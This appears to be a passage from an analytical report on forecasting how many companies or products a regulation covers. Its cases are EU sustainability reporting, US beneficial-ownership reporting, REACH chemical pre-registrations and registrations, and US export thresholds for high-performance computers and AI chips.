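National figures show how such a difference can arise. In Germany, which kept close to the text of the directive, about 500 companies had to report. Italy's securities regulator listed roughly 200 companies that did. Sweden applied the duty to companies with more than 250 employees, whether or not they were public-interest entities, and expected about 1,600 to report, about three times as many as Germany with an eighth of the population. The Commission could get headcounts from company databases, but in 2014 it could not have learned from them what the Swedish parliament would decide. Under the Commission's manual, officials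 do not have to predict such choices, but here the choices substantially changed how many companies were covered.

The replacement, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, removed much of this uncertainty by covering all large companies, listed or not, and listed small and medium-sized ones. A company was large if it exceeded at least two of three limits: 250 employees, €40 million in turnover and €20 million in assets. The Commission estimated that 49,000 companies would have to report. Some AI laws also use turnover as a test.

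That is about four times the earlier 11,700, but the increase varied widely between countries. Germany has thousands of large family firms with no listed shares, and its justice ministry expected the number there to rise from about 500 to about 13,000, or 26 times as many. This was after the EU raised the two financial limits by a quarter in 2023 to allow for inflation. A German audit firm that planned for the EU's average increase would have hired far too few people.

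Even if the Commission had correctly predicted the number of covered companies, there would have been fewer reports than companies, because a subsidiary usually doesn't have to publish its own report if its parent's report includes it. A group with ten large subsidiaries might count as eleven companies but publish one report. To predict the number of reports, the Commission would have needed to know which companies owned which others and which groups would use the exemption.

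The forecast of 49,000 companies was never checked against an actual count. The first companies to report under the new directive, in 2025, were mostly those the old one had already covered. In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting for the rest by two years, before any of them had to file. In February 2026 it raised the thresholds substantially, so the directive now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Most estimates of the number still covered are roughly 5,000, about a tenth of the original forecast.

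The figures of 5,000 and 49,000 describe different laws, so their ratio of about 0.1 does not measure forecasting error and cannot be compared with the SEC's 0.22. The Commission may have estimated the scope of the 2022 text very well. It did not foresee that governments worried about competitiveness would abandon most of that text within four years, and nobody could have learned that from a company database.

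### The owners of 32.6 million companies

The largest of these forecasts comes from the United States. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, small companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owns or controls them, to make it harder to hide money behind shell companies. Each state keeps its own register of companies, but there is no single national register. The law exempts 23 kinds of company, and state registers do not generally record the facts that determine which companies are exempt. One exemption covers companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in sales and an American office.

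In its December 2021 proposal, FinCEN expected about 25 million existing companies to report. In the final rule, less than ten months later, it expected 32.6 million in the first year and about 5 million new ones each year after that. The definition of a covered company hardly changed, so most of the 30% increase must have come from different estimates of how many companies exist. Even A, usually the most reliable term in the formula, was uncertain by several million in this case.

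Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. By early December 2024 FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports. Then a court in Texas blocked the law nationwide, and for several weeks courts alternately restored and suspended the duty to file. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies and their American owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and there are probably no more than tens of thousands of them.

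FinCEN had received 10 million filings, about a third of the 32.6 million it had forecast, but the deadline was still four weeks away and people tend to leave paperwork until the end. Even so, to match the forecast, more than 22 million companies would have had to file in those four weeks, over twice as many as in the previous eleven months. Many owners of small companies had probably never heard of the law. If it had survived, the count at the deadline would very likely have been well below 32.6 million, and FinCEN, like the SEC, would have had to ask whether the missing companies were exempt or had simply not filed.

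A wrong forecast and a repealed law call for different improvements to the forecasting method. The SEC could have surveyed 200 manufacturers by phone before settling on its estimate of 5,994, but FinCEN could not have learned from any survey that its rule would stop applying to nearly everyone it covered. The distinction matters less for planning. A software company that built a product for 49,000 European reporting companies has about the same number of unsold licences whether the Commission miscounted or the EU later changed the law.

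## REACH: far too few pre-registrations predicted, then too many registrations

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's main chemicals law, in force since June 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and show that people can use it safely. The law mostly targeted "existing" chemicals, those on the market before 1981, which dominated the trade but had been subject to much weaker testing rules than newer ones.

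Companies could not prepare data on tens of thousands of old chemicals at once, so the law gave them two steps. Between 1 June and 1 December 2008, a company could pre-register a chemical for free by submitting a few details. A company that did so could keep selling the chemical until its full registration dossier was due. The deadline was 2010 for the most hazardous chemicals and those made or imported in volumes of 1,000 tonnes a year or more, 2013 for volumes above 100 tonnes, and 2018 for the rest. Full registration requires a fee and often new safety tests. One multigenerational rat study costs up to €2 million per chemical, according to Gilbert (2011) in *Nature*.

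Officials underestimated the number of free filings by a factor of about 15 and overestimated how many chemicals companies would pay to register.

### 2.75 million filings from 65,000 companies

The Commission and ECHA expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations, according to *REACH implementation status report*, a December 2008 slide deck by Erwin Annys of Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. The slides give the basis of the forecast as 30,000 substances, with an average of five manufacturers or importers each. That comes to only 150,000, so the forecasters must have used a higher average or added something that the slides leave out.

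The *General Report of the European Chemicals Agency 2008* (2009) gives a lower forecast. It says the Commission estimated, when drafting the law, that industry would submit just over 130,000 pre-registrations for more than 70,000 substances. ECHA seems to have switched between baselines when it described the result. On 2 December, it had counted 2.2 million pre-registrations and said this was about 15 times more than expected, which implies a forecast of roughly 147,000. A week later, it had counted 2.6 million and said this was more than 20 times the expected volume, which implies a forecast of 130,000 at most.

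The final count was just over 2.75 million, which was 14 to 15 times the forecast of 180,000 to 200,000 and 21 times the older forecast.

Both forecasts are for the number of filings. Officials also forecast the number of companies, but the original source is hard to find. Premium Beauty News (2009), a cosmetics trade outlet, reported that officials had expected 27,000 companies to submit 180,000 pre-registrations for 29,000 substances. These figures make it possible to separate the error in the number of companies from the error in filings per company.

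| Unit | Forecast | Actual | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registrations | 180,000 | 2,750,000 | 15.3 |
| Companies | 27,000 | 65,000 | 2.4 |
| Pre-registrations per company | 6.7 | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| Substances | 29,000 | 146,014 | 5.0 |

The predicted number of companies was too low by a factor of 2.4, an error similar to some of those for the GDPR. The larger error was in predicting how many chemicals each company would list.

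The forecast of 27,000 may have been too low because the forecasters were thinking of the chemical industry. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) for REACH counted 22,890 chemical enterprises in the EU's 15 member countries at the time. But a car maker or a paint shop that imports a tonne of solvent also has to register it, and no industry code identifies such firms.

The figure of 65,000 companies is an imperfect measure of how many the law covered. ECHA found that some of them were not entitled to pre-register. About 22,000, a third of the total, were in the UK, although the UK accounted for 12% of the EU's chemical output. Chemistry World (2008) reported speculation that a fairly large number of companies in other countries had failed to file. An ECHA spokesman said it was "extremely difficult to know" whether every company had met its obligations.

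### Why companies filed for chemicals they did not sell

A company that missed the pre-registration deadline had to stop making or importing the chemical until it had submitted a full dossier. Pre-registering an extra chemical only meant adding a line to a spreadsheet, so a cautious company would list everything it might sell.

Some companies went further and pre-registered the EU's entire inventory of existing chemicals, which has about 100,000 entries, many of them long out of production. European Rubber Journal's *Pre-register for REACH, only if you intend to register* reported that two companies had done this by September 2008. Those two alone could have accounted for all the pre-registrations forecast, and 28 such companies would have produced more than ECHA received from all 65,000 companies. ECHA asked companies not to do this, and required its approval before anyone submitted more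 than 10,000 substances in bulk files. Azelis, a chemicals distributor, still pre-registered more than 100,000 chemicals to make sure that nobody could ban any of its mixtures, according to Chemistry World. BASF, the world's largest chemicals company, submitted around 40,000 pre-registrations for about 8,000 products, mainly because it made similar products in Europe and also reimported them.

Legal uncertainty increased the number of pre-registrations. While companies were already filing, the Commission decided that carbon and graphite would not be exempt. Officials were also late to settle how the law applied to reimported and recovered substances, and some companies filed twice to be safe. Others pre-registered alloys when they should have listed the metals in them. Official publicity also encouraged filing. In April 2008 Günter Verheugen, the responsible commissioner, urged every manufacturer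 and importer to pre-register as soon as possible and "to be safe", in a statement quoted in Process Engineering's *REACH* (2008).

In the summer of 2008 Jo Lloyd, who worked for an advisory service set up by the British chemical industry, told Chemistry World that there would be at least 500,000 pre-registrations and perhaps a million, because more companies than expected were getting ready to file. Lloyd's forecast, which came from talking to the companies, was too low by a factor of 3 to 5, but it was much closer than the official one. By September ECHA had received 352,641 pre-registrations, nearly twice the official forecast, with more than two months to go. Chemistry World later reported, in an interview with ECHA's director, Geert Dancet, that there had been no way of knowing how many submissions to expect, which is too generous given Lloyd's forecast and the September count.

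The bulk-filing tool for ECHA's computer system, REACH-IT, was promised for mid-June but did not work until 22 July. Half of all submissions arrived in the last three weeks, and the number of people using the system at peak hours rose from under 2,000 in October to over 4,000 in late November. ECHA had to add capacity several times, according to its *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008). On the final day it opened a simple web form in case the system failed, but the form proved unnecessary. ECHA's *REACH-IT usage lower than expected on the last day* (2008) described fast response times and fewer users than expected.

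The unexpected volume of pre-registrations mostly disrupted ECHA's other work. ECHA delayed expanding its capacity to evaluate dossiers and twice postponed online submission of full dossiers, so companies sent about 1,500 of them by registered mail or courier. Its staff also screened some 12,000 substances that lacked an official number and sent companies more than 9,000 emails about them. The low forecast was only partly to blame, because the contractors building REACH-IT were already running late before the first filing came in.

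### Hartung and Rovida's 68,000 chemicals

In August 2009 Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, and Costanza Rovida, a consultant chemist, used the 146,014 pre-registered substances to argue in *Nature* that officials had badly underestimated how many chemicals would need safety testing. Their full analysis, *Re-evaluation of animal numbers and costs for in vivo tests* (2009), estimated that REACH covered 68,000 to 101,000 chemicals, compared with the earlier estimate of 29,000. They calculated that testing would take 54 million animals and €9.5 billion over ten years, and called for a moratorium on some of the tests.

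Hartung and Rovida got their lower figure, about 67,000, by updating the Commission's estimate of 29,000. That estimate was based on data from the 1990s, and the European chemical industry had since grown by 97%, with new member states adding another 18%, so they multiplied 29,000 by 1.97 and then by 1.18. For the upper figure, they counted the pre-registrations marked for the 2010 and 2013 deadlines, keeping only existing chemicals with an official number. This left 47,858 for 2010 and 53,040 for 2013, or about 101,000 in total.

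Within days, ECHA objected in *New study inaccurate on the number of test animals for REACH* (2009) that a bigger industry mostly makes more of the same chemicals, so the link between economic growth and the number of substances was "either non existent or at best, negligible". The pre-registration list was also a poor guide, because companies had copied in the whole inventory and marked all of it for 2010 or 2013, the deadlines for chemicals made in larger amounts. ECHA's best estimate for the 2010 deadline was slightly over 9,000 substances, close to the Commission's original 8,730. It concluded that the final number would be slightly higher than the Commission had predicted.

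Richard Denison, a scientist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, checked the arithmetic in a blog post, *Talk about over-reaching* (2009). He pointed out that Hartung and Rovida themselves wrote that old chemicals made up 97% of those in use. If 38,000 chemicals had joined the original 30,000 since the mid-1990s, the old ones would have made up well under half. Companies had notified only about 4,400 new chemicals since 1981.

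In the comments under the post, Rovida agreed that companies would not register everything on the list, and described the 101,000 as a maximum. She defended the 68,000 by arguing that sales volumes had risen and that the final law was more demanding than the draft. Higher volumes can bring existing chemicals under REACH, as when a factory doubles its output of a dye from 700 kilograms to 1.4 tonnes. But doubling the whole industry's output would double the number of covered chemicals only if a very large number had been produced in amounts just under a tonne, and neither researcher showed that.

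Their distrust of the official figure was understandable, since officials had just underestimated pre-registrations by a factor of 15. But officials had misjudged how freely companies would file, which had little to do with how many chemicals the companies sold.

News reports of the study said it predicted 20 times as many test animals as officials had expected, while ECHA put the multiple at six. The higher multiple compares 54 million animals with a Commission estimate of 2.6 million, which left out offspring born during reproductive tests. The lower one compares the same 54 million with a later estimate of 9 million, which includes them.

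### Fewer chemicals at each deadline

By the first registration deadline, 30 November 2010, ECHA had received 24,675 dossiers. They covered about 3,400 existing chemicals, 28% fewer than the 4,700 the agency had expected, Chemistry World reported. Dancet suggested that the industry lists behind the 4,700 may have contained "some exaggeration", and that some companies had reassessed their volumes to qualify for a later deadline.

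The 28% understates how far off the earlier forecast was. Only 15 months earlier, in its reply to Hartung and Rovida, ECHA had expected slightly over 9,000 substances, and it cut that forecast almost in half by the deadline. The error ratio is 0.38 against the earlier forecast and 0.72 against the later one.

The number of dossiers was in line with the original estimate, because there were fewer chemicals than predicted but more companies registered each one. ECHA was relieved, since each dossier brings in a fee, and it said that its funding for the coming years was safe (reported in Premium Beauty News, 2010). This did little to reassure manufacturers who buy chemicals. The number of chemicals mattered more to them than the number of dossiers, because they needed to know whether a particular solvent would still be on sale.

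For 2013 ECHA asked the companies that had pre-registered what they meant to register. Their answers pointed to about 3,000 additional substances, and companies registered 2,998. But according to ECHA's *General Report 2013* (2014), companies did not register around 900 of the intended substances and registered about 800 unannounced ones. The answers therefore predicted the total closely but were wrong about nearly a third of the individual substances. The main reasons companies gave for the missing 900 were that they had postponed registration until 2018, registered the substance under a different identifier or stopped supplying it.

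The same report describes the roughly 7,500 substances registered by then as "broadly in line with the original estimates" of the Commission. Whether that is accurate depends on which estimate is used. In 2009 ECHA gave the Commission's forecasts as 8,700 substances for the first deadline and 7,500 for the second, or 16,200 in all. Only about 6,000 of those needed a full set of data. The number registered is close to that smaller figure, but it presumably also includes substances that needed less data.

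The last deadline, in May 2018, was for chemicals made or imported in amounts of 1 to 100 tonnes. In a plan published in January 2015, ECHA expected up to 70,000 registrations (Crowell & Moring, *The ECHA Expects Up to 70,000 Registrations of Little Known Chemicals*, 2015). It received 33,363 dossiers and had granted registration numbers to 32,515 of them by early September 2018 (Food Packaging Forum, 2018). These covered 10,708 substances, 7,462 of them new to the register. The forecast was an upper limit, so the lower count does not contradict it, but a limit more than twice the outcome is a poor guide to how many staff to hire.

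| Deadline | What the figure counts | Forecast | Actual | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Existing substances | 4,700 | 3,400 | 0.72 |
| 2013 | Additional substances | 3,000 | 2,998 | 1.00 |
| 2018 | Dossiers | up to 70,000 | 33,363 | 0.48 |
| All, by 2018 | Dossiers | 90,000 | 88,319 | 0.98 |
| All, by 2018 | Substances | 30,000 | 21,551 | 0.72 |

The overall forecast of 90,000 dossiers was almost exact. ECHA's 2015 forecast for the 2018 deadline was worse, even though the agency had already been through two deadlines. It allowed for 70,000 dossiers in 2018, which would have brought the total, including those from 2010 and 2013, to nearly 104,000.

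The ratio of 0.72 for substances probably makes the prediction look more accurate than it was. According to Chemistry World, the figure of 30,000 referred to chemicals introduced before 1981. Companies registered about 13,900 of those for the three deadlines (3,400, 2,998 and 7,462). Most of the other 7,700 substances on the register are presumably newer, including those notified under the previous law, which REACH treats as registered. If so, the like-for-like ratio is about 0.46.

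Hartung and Rovida's estimates were therefore much too high. The final 21,551 substances are 32% of their lower figure and 21% of their upper one. ECHA correctly rejected both figures, but it expected slightly more than the original estimate, which was itself too high.

The counts alone cannot settle the argument about animal testing, because the number of animals used also depends on how much testing companies do for each chemical. According to ECHA, companies proposed 563 animal tests for the 2013 deadline. A small number of tests could mean that existing data and alternative methods were good enough, as ECHA had predicted, or that companies left gaps in their safety data. Gilbert reported in 2011 that companies had failed to fill such gaps and that regulators had done little to press them.

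Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many companies would register. But only companies that intended to register a substance were supposed to pre-register it, so the forecast that 27,000 companies would pre-register was in effect also a forecast of how many would register. According to 3E, a firm that sells compliance services, 13,620 companies eventually registered, about half that forecast. Registration was expensive, whereas pre-registration was free and drew 2.4 times as many companies as forecast.

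### The price of a filing

This is mostly because a company files when filing costs less than the expected loss from not filing. That expected loss is the chance that the company will need the filing multiplied by what it would lose without it.

Suppose a trader lists 1,000 chemicals and thinks each has a 1% chance of ever being one it imports at a tonne a year. Losing a chemical that it does import would cost it €20,000 in profit, so the expected loss from not pre-registering is €200 per chemical. Adding a line to a bulk file costs perhaps €1 of staff time, so the trader pre-registers all 1,000, although it expects to need only ten. When the registration deadline comes, a dossier costs, say, €50,000 per chemical, which is more than the €20,000 at stake. The trader therefore registers none and drops the ten it was importing. The agency has counted 1,000 pre-registrations and no registrations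 from a trader with ten chemicals covered by the law.

In its 2003 impact assessment, the Commission described registration as an "investment decision" between paying for the tests and withdrawing the chemical, and warned that testing would cost more per tonne for chemicals sold in small volumes. It still expected withdrawals to be limited, partly because it had cut the testing requirements for the smallest volumes. The forecast of 30,000 does not seem to have allowed for many withdrawals. Christel Musset, ECHA's director of registration, said in 2018 that the forecasts represented "the market as it was at the time", some 15 years earlier, and that companies had since made business decisions not to register some chemicals (ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018)). In the formula for scope estimates, the forecasters apparently left r at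 about 1 both times, but it was far above 1 for pre-registration and below 1 for registration.

Not every missing chemical was withdrawn because of REACH. Some had probably left the market earlier, and some companies may be selling unregistered chemicals illegally. Evidence from 2013 suggests that few important chemicals disappeared, since ECHA heard no complaints from industry about the 900 substances whose expected registrations did not arrive.

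Companies' stated intentions were also a poor guide when stating them cost nothing. In 2008, 25,000 companies indicated that they would register about 50,000 different substances by the 2010 deadline, but companies registered only some 3,400 existing substances. The Chemical Business Association, a British trade association, later surveyed its members, who expected to register about 2,000 of their 8,000 pre-registered substances. Its director warned that the official forecast would be "massively exceeded" if this 25% rate applied more broadly, European Rubber Journal reported in *A quarter of UK REACH pre-registrations to advance to registration*. At that rate, the 2.75 million pre-registrations would have led to nearly 690,000 dossiers, but only 88,319 arrived, equivalent to 3% of pre-registrations. The survey for the 2013 deadline was far more accurate, probably because companies were already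 paying to prepare their dossiers by then.

Even a small charge would have reduced the number of pre-registrations in 2008. At €10 per substance, pre-registering the whole inventory would have cost a distributor about €1 million, and probably nobody would have done it. BASF's 40,000 filings would have cost €400,000, which it might well have paid to protect its sales. The charge would have removed the least informative filings first, but it might also have deterred some small importers that needed to file. Early notification duties in AI laws involve the same trade-off.

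## Export controls: a fixed technical line and a technology that keeps improving

A threshold set in computing speed goes out of date much faster than REACH's thresholds, which are set in tonnes, because a speed that only a national laboratory can afford in one decade may be available in an office computer in the next. The share of products above the threshold (t in the earlier formula) therefore rises every year unless someone changes the rule. The US government changed its export controls on high-performance computers at least eight times between 1994 and 2006, mostly for this reason.

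### Four tiers of countries

The United States controlled these computers to stop other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines. In the 1980s, it and Japan, the main suppliers, jointly controlled the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. In 1991, the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculate MTOPS from a computer's specifications, so the figure measures the machine's theoretical speed, not how fast it runs a particular program.

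The threshold was soon too low. The rules treated makers of office workstations as supercomputer companies, and in early 1993 an employee of one such maker, Silicon Graphics, pressed President Clinton to raise the threshold. A Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised it to 1,500 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers with different thresholds, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out.

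| Tier | Countries | Exporters need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others | Exports essentially banned |

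A 5,000-MTOPS server therefore needed a licence for sale to a Chinese missile institute but not to a Chinese bank. Exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had, and GAO found that they often lacked the information to do so. Because the licence requirement depended on the buyer, a list of products could not have shown how many sales the rule covered.

### Forecasting a date instead of a number

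The government's advisers forecast when ordinary machines would cross a threshold, but they did not forecast the number of exporters or licences. Goodman and his co-authors had about three months for their study, which looked for a range of speeds in which a threshold made sense. The bottom was the speed below which computers were too small, cheap and numerous to track. The study assumed that a model became untraceable about two years after its launch. The top was the speed at which important military uses began, roughly 7,000 MTOPS for weapons research and 10,000 for military operations.

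Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By this forecast, the government's civilian threshold of 7,000 for tier 3 would be out of date within one or two years. The military threshold of 2,000 was out of date from the start, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every 12 months, but the thresholds did not change for three and a half years.

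The forecast is hard to assess because "uncontrollable" is a judgement, not a count. The study suggested that computers might become difficult to track once companies had sold between 200 and several thousand. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for its conclusions, and found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from unrestricted foreign suppliers. The Bureau of Export Administration announced in 1998 that the study's predictions had "proved correct", but it described them as predicting wide availability of computers above 2,000 MTOPS by 1997, whereas the study's figure was 7,500.

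Manufacturers' figures allow a better check. GAO's *Export Controls* (November 1999) reported that two new desktop computer chips had already passed the 2,000 MTOPS threshold on their own: AMD's Athlon at 2,130 and Motorola's G4, used in Apple's new Power Mac, at 2,469. A server with eight Intel processors reached 8,983 MTOPS, above the civilian threshold of 7,000.

Judged by eight-processor servers, the forecast of 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade was about a year early. Manufacturers expected such servers to reach 12,251 MTOPS in July 2000, and officials expected 26,000 in early 2001. If performance doubles every 18 months, a one-year error in the date corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in speed, which is much smaller than the factor of 15 for REACH pre-registrations. The Stanford study also covered larger machines from other makers, which might give a different result.

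### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The lifetime of a threshold depends on how far it stands above today's ordinary machine and how quickly machines improve:

T = D × log₂(L / P)

Here T is the time until an ordinary machine reaches the threshold, D is the time in which performance doubles, L is the threshold and P is the performance of an ordinary machine today. Suppose an office computer runs at 250 MTOPS, the threshold is 2,000 and performance doubles every 18 months. The threshold is eight times the computer's performance, or three doublings, so an ordinary machine would reach it in 54 months. Doubling the threshold to 4,000 would add only 18 months.

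The formula works fairly well on the real figures. In July 1999 the government raised the civilian threshold for tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS, 5.8 times the speed of that autumn's Athlon. With a doubling time of 18 months, the formula predicts that desktop computers would reach the threshold after about 46 months, in mid-2003. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The fastest had almost reached the threshold, which implies a doubling time of 20 to 25 months.

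A forecaster who misjudges today's performance by a factor of two will be wrong by only one doubling time about when machines will cross a fixed threshold. The number of machines covered can change much more abruptly, because each step down in performance reaches a larger market. A 1998 industry study projected that companies would sell fewer than 200,000 computers with room for eight processors in 2000, but about 550,000 with room for four. If buyers filled every slot, lowering the threshold from just below the speed of the eight-processor machines to just below that of the four-processor machines would roughly halve it but cover nearly four times as many computers. Desktops sold in far larger numbers than either.

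The government raised the civilian threshold for tier 3 five times between July 1999 and January 2002. The right-hand column below shows what the original threshold of 7,000 would have been if it had doubled every 18 months from January 1996.

| Announced | Civilian threshold, tier 3 (MTOPS) | 7,000 doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 35,000 |
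| February 2000 | 20,000 | 46,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 71,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 112,000 |

Over the six years, the threshold doubled about every 15 months on average, but the increases were very uneven. It lagged far behind the trend in 1999 and then overtook it in a single step. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) ended the separate threshold for military buyers in tier 3 and raised the tier 2 threshold to 45,000. Three months later, the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1, so tier 2 countries no longer had a threshold.

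Officials based these increases on forecasts that looked only months ahead. They set the 12,300 threshold just above the 12,251 MTOPS that manufacturers expected an eight-processor server to reach a year later. If performance doubles every 18 months, that margin equals about three days of progress. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials set the August 2000 threshold at 28,000 MTOPS based on the industry's forecast of a 26,000-MTOPS machine in early 2001, a margin of about two months' progress.

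Such short forecasts are easier to get right, but they came from companies that wanted higher thresholds and had little reason to be cautious about how quickly new machines would spread. In late 2001 the administration predicted that powerful computers, mainly servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and it used this prediction to justify raising the threshold to 190,000. IT World Canada's *GAO* reported that GAO found the increase inadequately justified, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis.

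The law also slowed some of the increases. From 1998 exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the president could raise that threshold only six months after reporting to Congress. If performance doubles every 18 months, it grows by 26% in six months, so a new threshold that was right on the day of the report would need to be 26% higher by the time it took effect. Congress had also required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to tier 3, and the 1999 increases did not change that figure. Commerce warned that the checks would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper, though according to GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1999), it had no analysis showing when.

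### Licences, notices and computers

The higher thresholds of 1996 initially reduced the number of licences sharply. Exporters filed 459 applications for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 125 in 1997, while approvals fell from 395 to 42. GAO cautioned that the new thresholds might not explain the whole decline. Under the new thresholds, almost 96% of exports over about two years needed no licence.

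After exporters had sent several computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer without a licence, Congress added the duty to notify. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the notice became a licence application. The rule that introduced the notices, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), estimates that each would take 52.5 minutes to complete. It does not estimate how many notices to expect or how many small businesses the rule would affect. American agencies can issue rules on military and foreign affairs without proposing them for public comment, and when they do, the Regulatory Flexibility Act does not apply.

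The bureau could have made a rough forecast from its own records. Commerce told GAO that exports to nine buyers made up 2.61% of earlier unlicensed exports. That implies about 345 unlicensed exports to tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997, or roughly 200 a year. Exporters then filed 938 notices in thirteen and a half months, or about 830 a year. Assuming one notice per export, a forecast that continued the earlier rate would have had an error ratio of about 4.

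Part of that gap is a difference in units, because a notice is only a proposed sale. Exporters reported 390 completed exports to tier 3 in the first year after Congress passed the law, about twice the earlier rate, although the earlier records were incomplete.

| Unit | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications, all countries | Fiscal year 1995 | 459 |
| Licence applications, all countries | Fiscal year 1997 | 125 |
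| Notices | February 1998 to March 1999 | 938 |
| Notices that became licence applications | February 1998 to March 1999 | 101 |
| Applications made directly | Early 1998 to March 1999 | 146 |
| Computers and upgrades approved for tier 3 | November 1997 to August 1999 | 4,092 |

These figures don't measure the number of exporters, and one company can file hundreds of notices. Some approved computers may never have been delivered, since customers cancel orders. GAO estimated that 141 of the 4,092 approvals, or 3.4%, required a licence because the buyer might be military or otherwise sensitive. That figure leaves out computers above 7,000 MTOPS, which needed a licence whoever bought them, so the total share needing a licence was higher. The share also differed between countries, at 70% for India, which had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and 2.5% for China.

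GAO found that when an agency's objection turned a notice into a licence application, exporters sometimes avoided licensing by cancelling the application and supplying a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

By fiscal year 2000, the reduction in licensing after 1996 had largely disappeared. Commerce approved 247 applications that year, denied 5 and returned 140 without a decision. The total of 392 was three times the number of applications in 1997, even though the government had raised the thresholds in July 1999 and twice more in 2000. Faster machines, growing sales and the notices probably all contributed to the increase.

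Licence numbers can also change when responsibility for items moves between agencies. In October 2013 the United States began moving less sensitive military items, starting with aircraft and engine parts, from the State Department's control list to Commerce's. A company that had needed a State Department licence for a part might then need one from Commerce, or none at all. More applications at Commerce would therefore not show that export controls covered more companies, so a forecast for that reform has to be compared with the combined total for both departments.

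### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

Even a perfectly timed threshold would have left a large gap, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that worked as one machine. Goodman and colleagues gave clusters minimal attention in 1995, though they warned that clusters were developing rapidly. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than twice the threshold that the government set for tier 3 over a year later. In December 2000, GAO called the controls ineffective for this reason. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory pointed out, however, that a cluster was harder to run than to build.

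Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had been somewhat more optimistic in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They thought hardware controls were still viable, although much weaker than before.

MTOPS had become a poor measure of single machines as well. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. If performance doubles every 18 months, that is equivalent to an 18-month error in forecasting when a machine would cross the threshold.

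In February 2006 the president announced a new formula called adjusted peak performance, which measures trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), put it into effect that April. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the president's report described the formula as better at separating specially ordered supercomputers from ordinary commercial machines.

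The new measure also made it harder to compare coverage before and after 2006, because two computers with the same MTOPS can have different scores under the new formula. Computers kept getting faster, and the government raised the new threshold after reports to Congress in February 2011 and June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

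### AI chips built to stay under the threshold

In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced thresholds for exporting AI training chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplies its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

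Only a handful of companies design such chips, and Nvidia sells most of them, so the designers were easy to count. Predicting which products they would sell once the rule existed was much harder. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia cut the data rate, which reduced performance less than cutting processing power would have. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

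A forecast based on Nvidia's existing sales to China would have been too high because the company could replace the covered chips with uncovered ones. The value of r in the formula for scope estimates fell well below 1 for products, while the number of companies selling AI chips to China hardly changed.

In October 2023 Commerce rewrote the rule. It dropped the data-exchange condition, added a test of performance per area of chip, and created a lower band of controls for some chips scoring 2,400 or more. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, or 1.3% below the start of the lower band.

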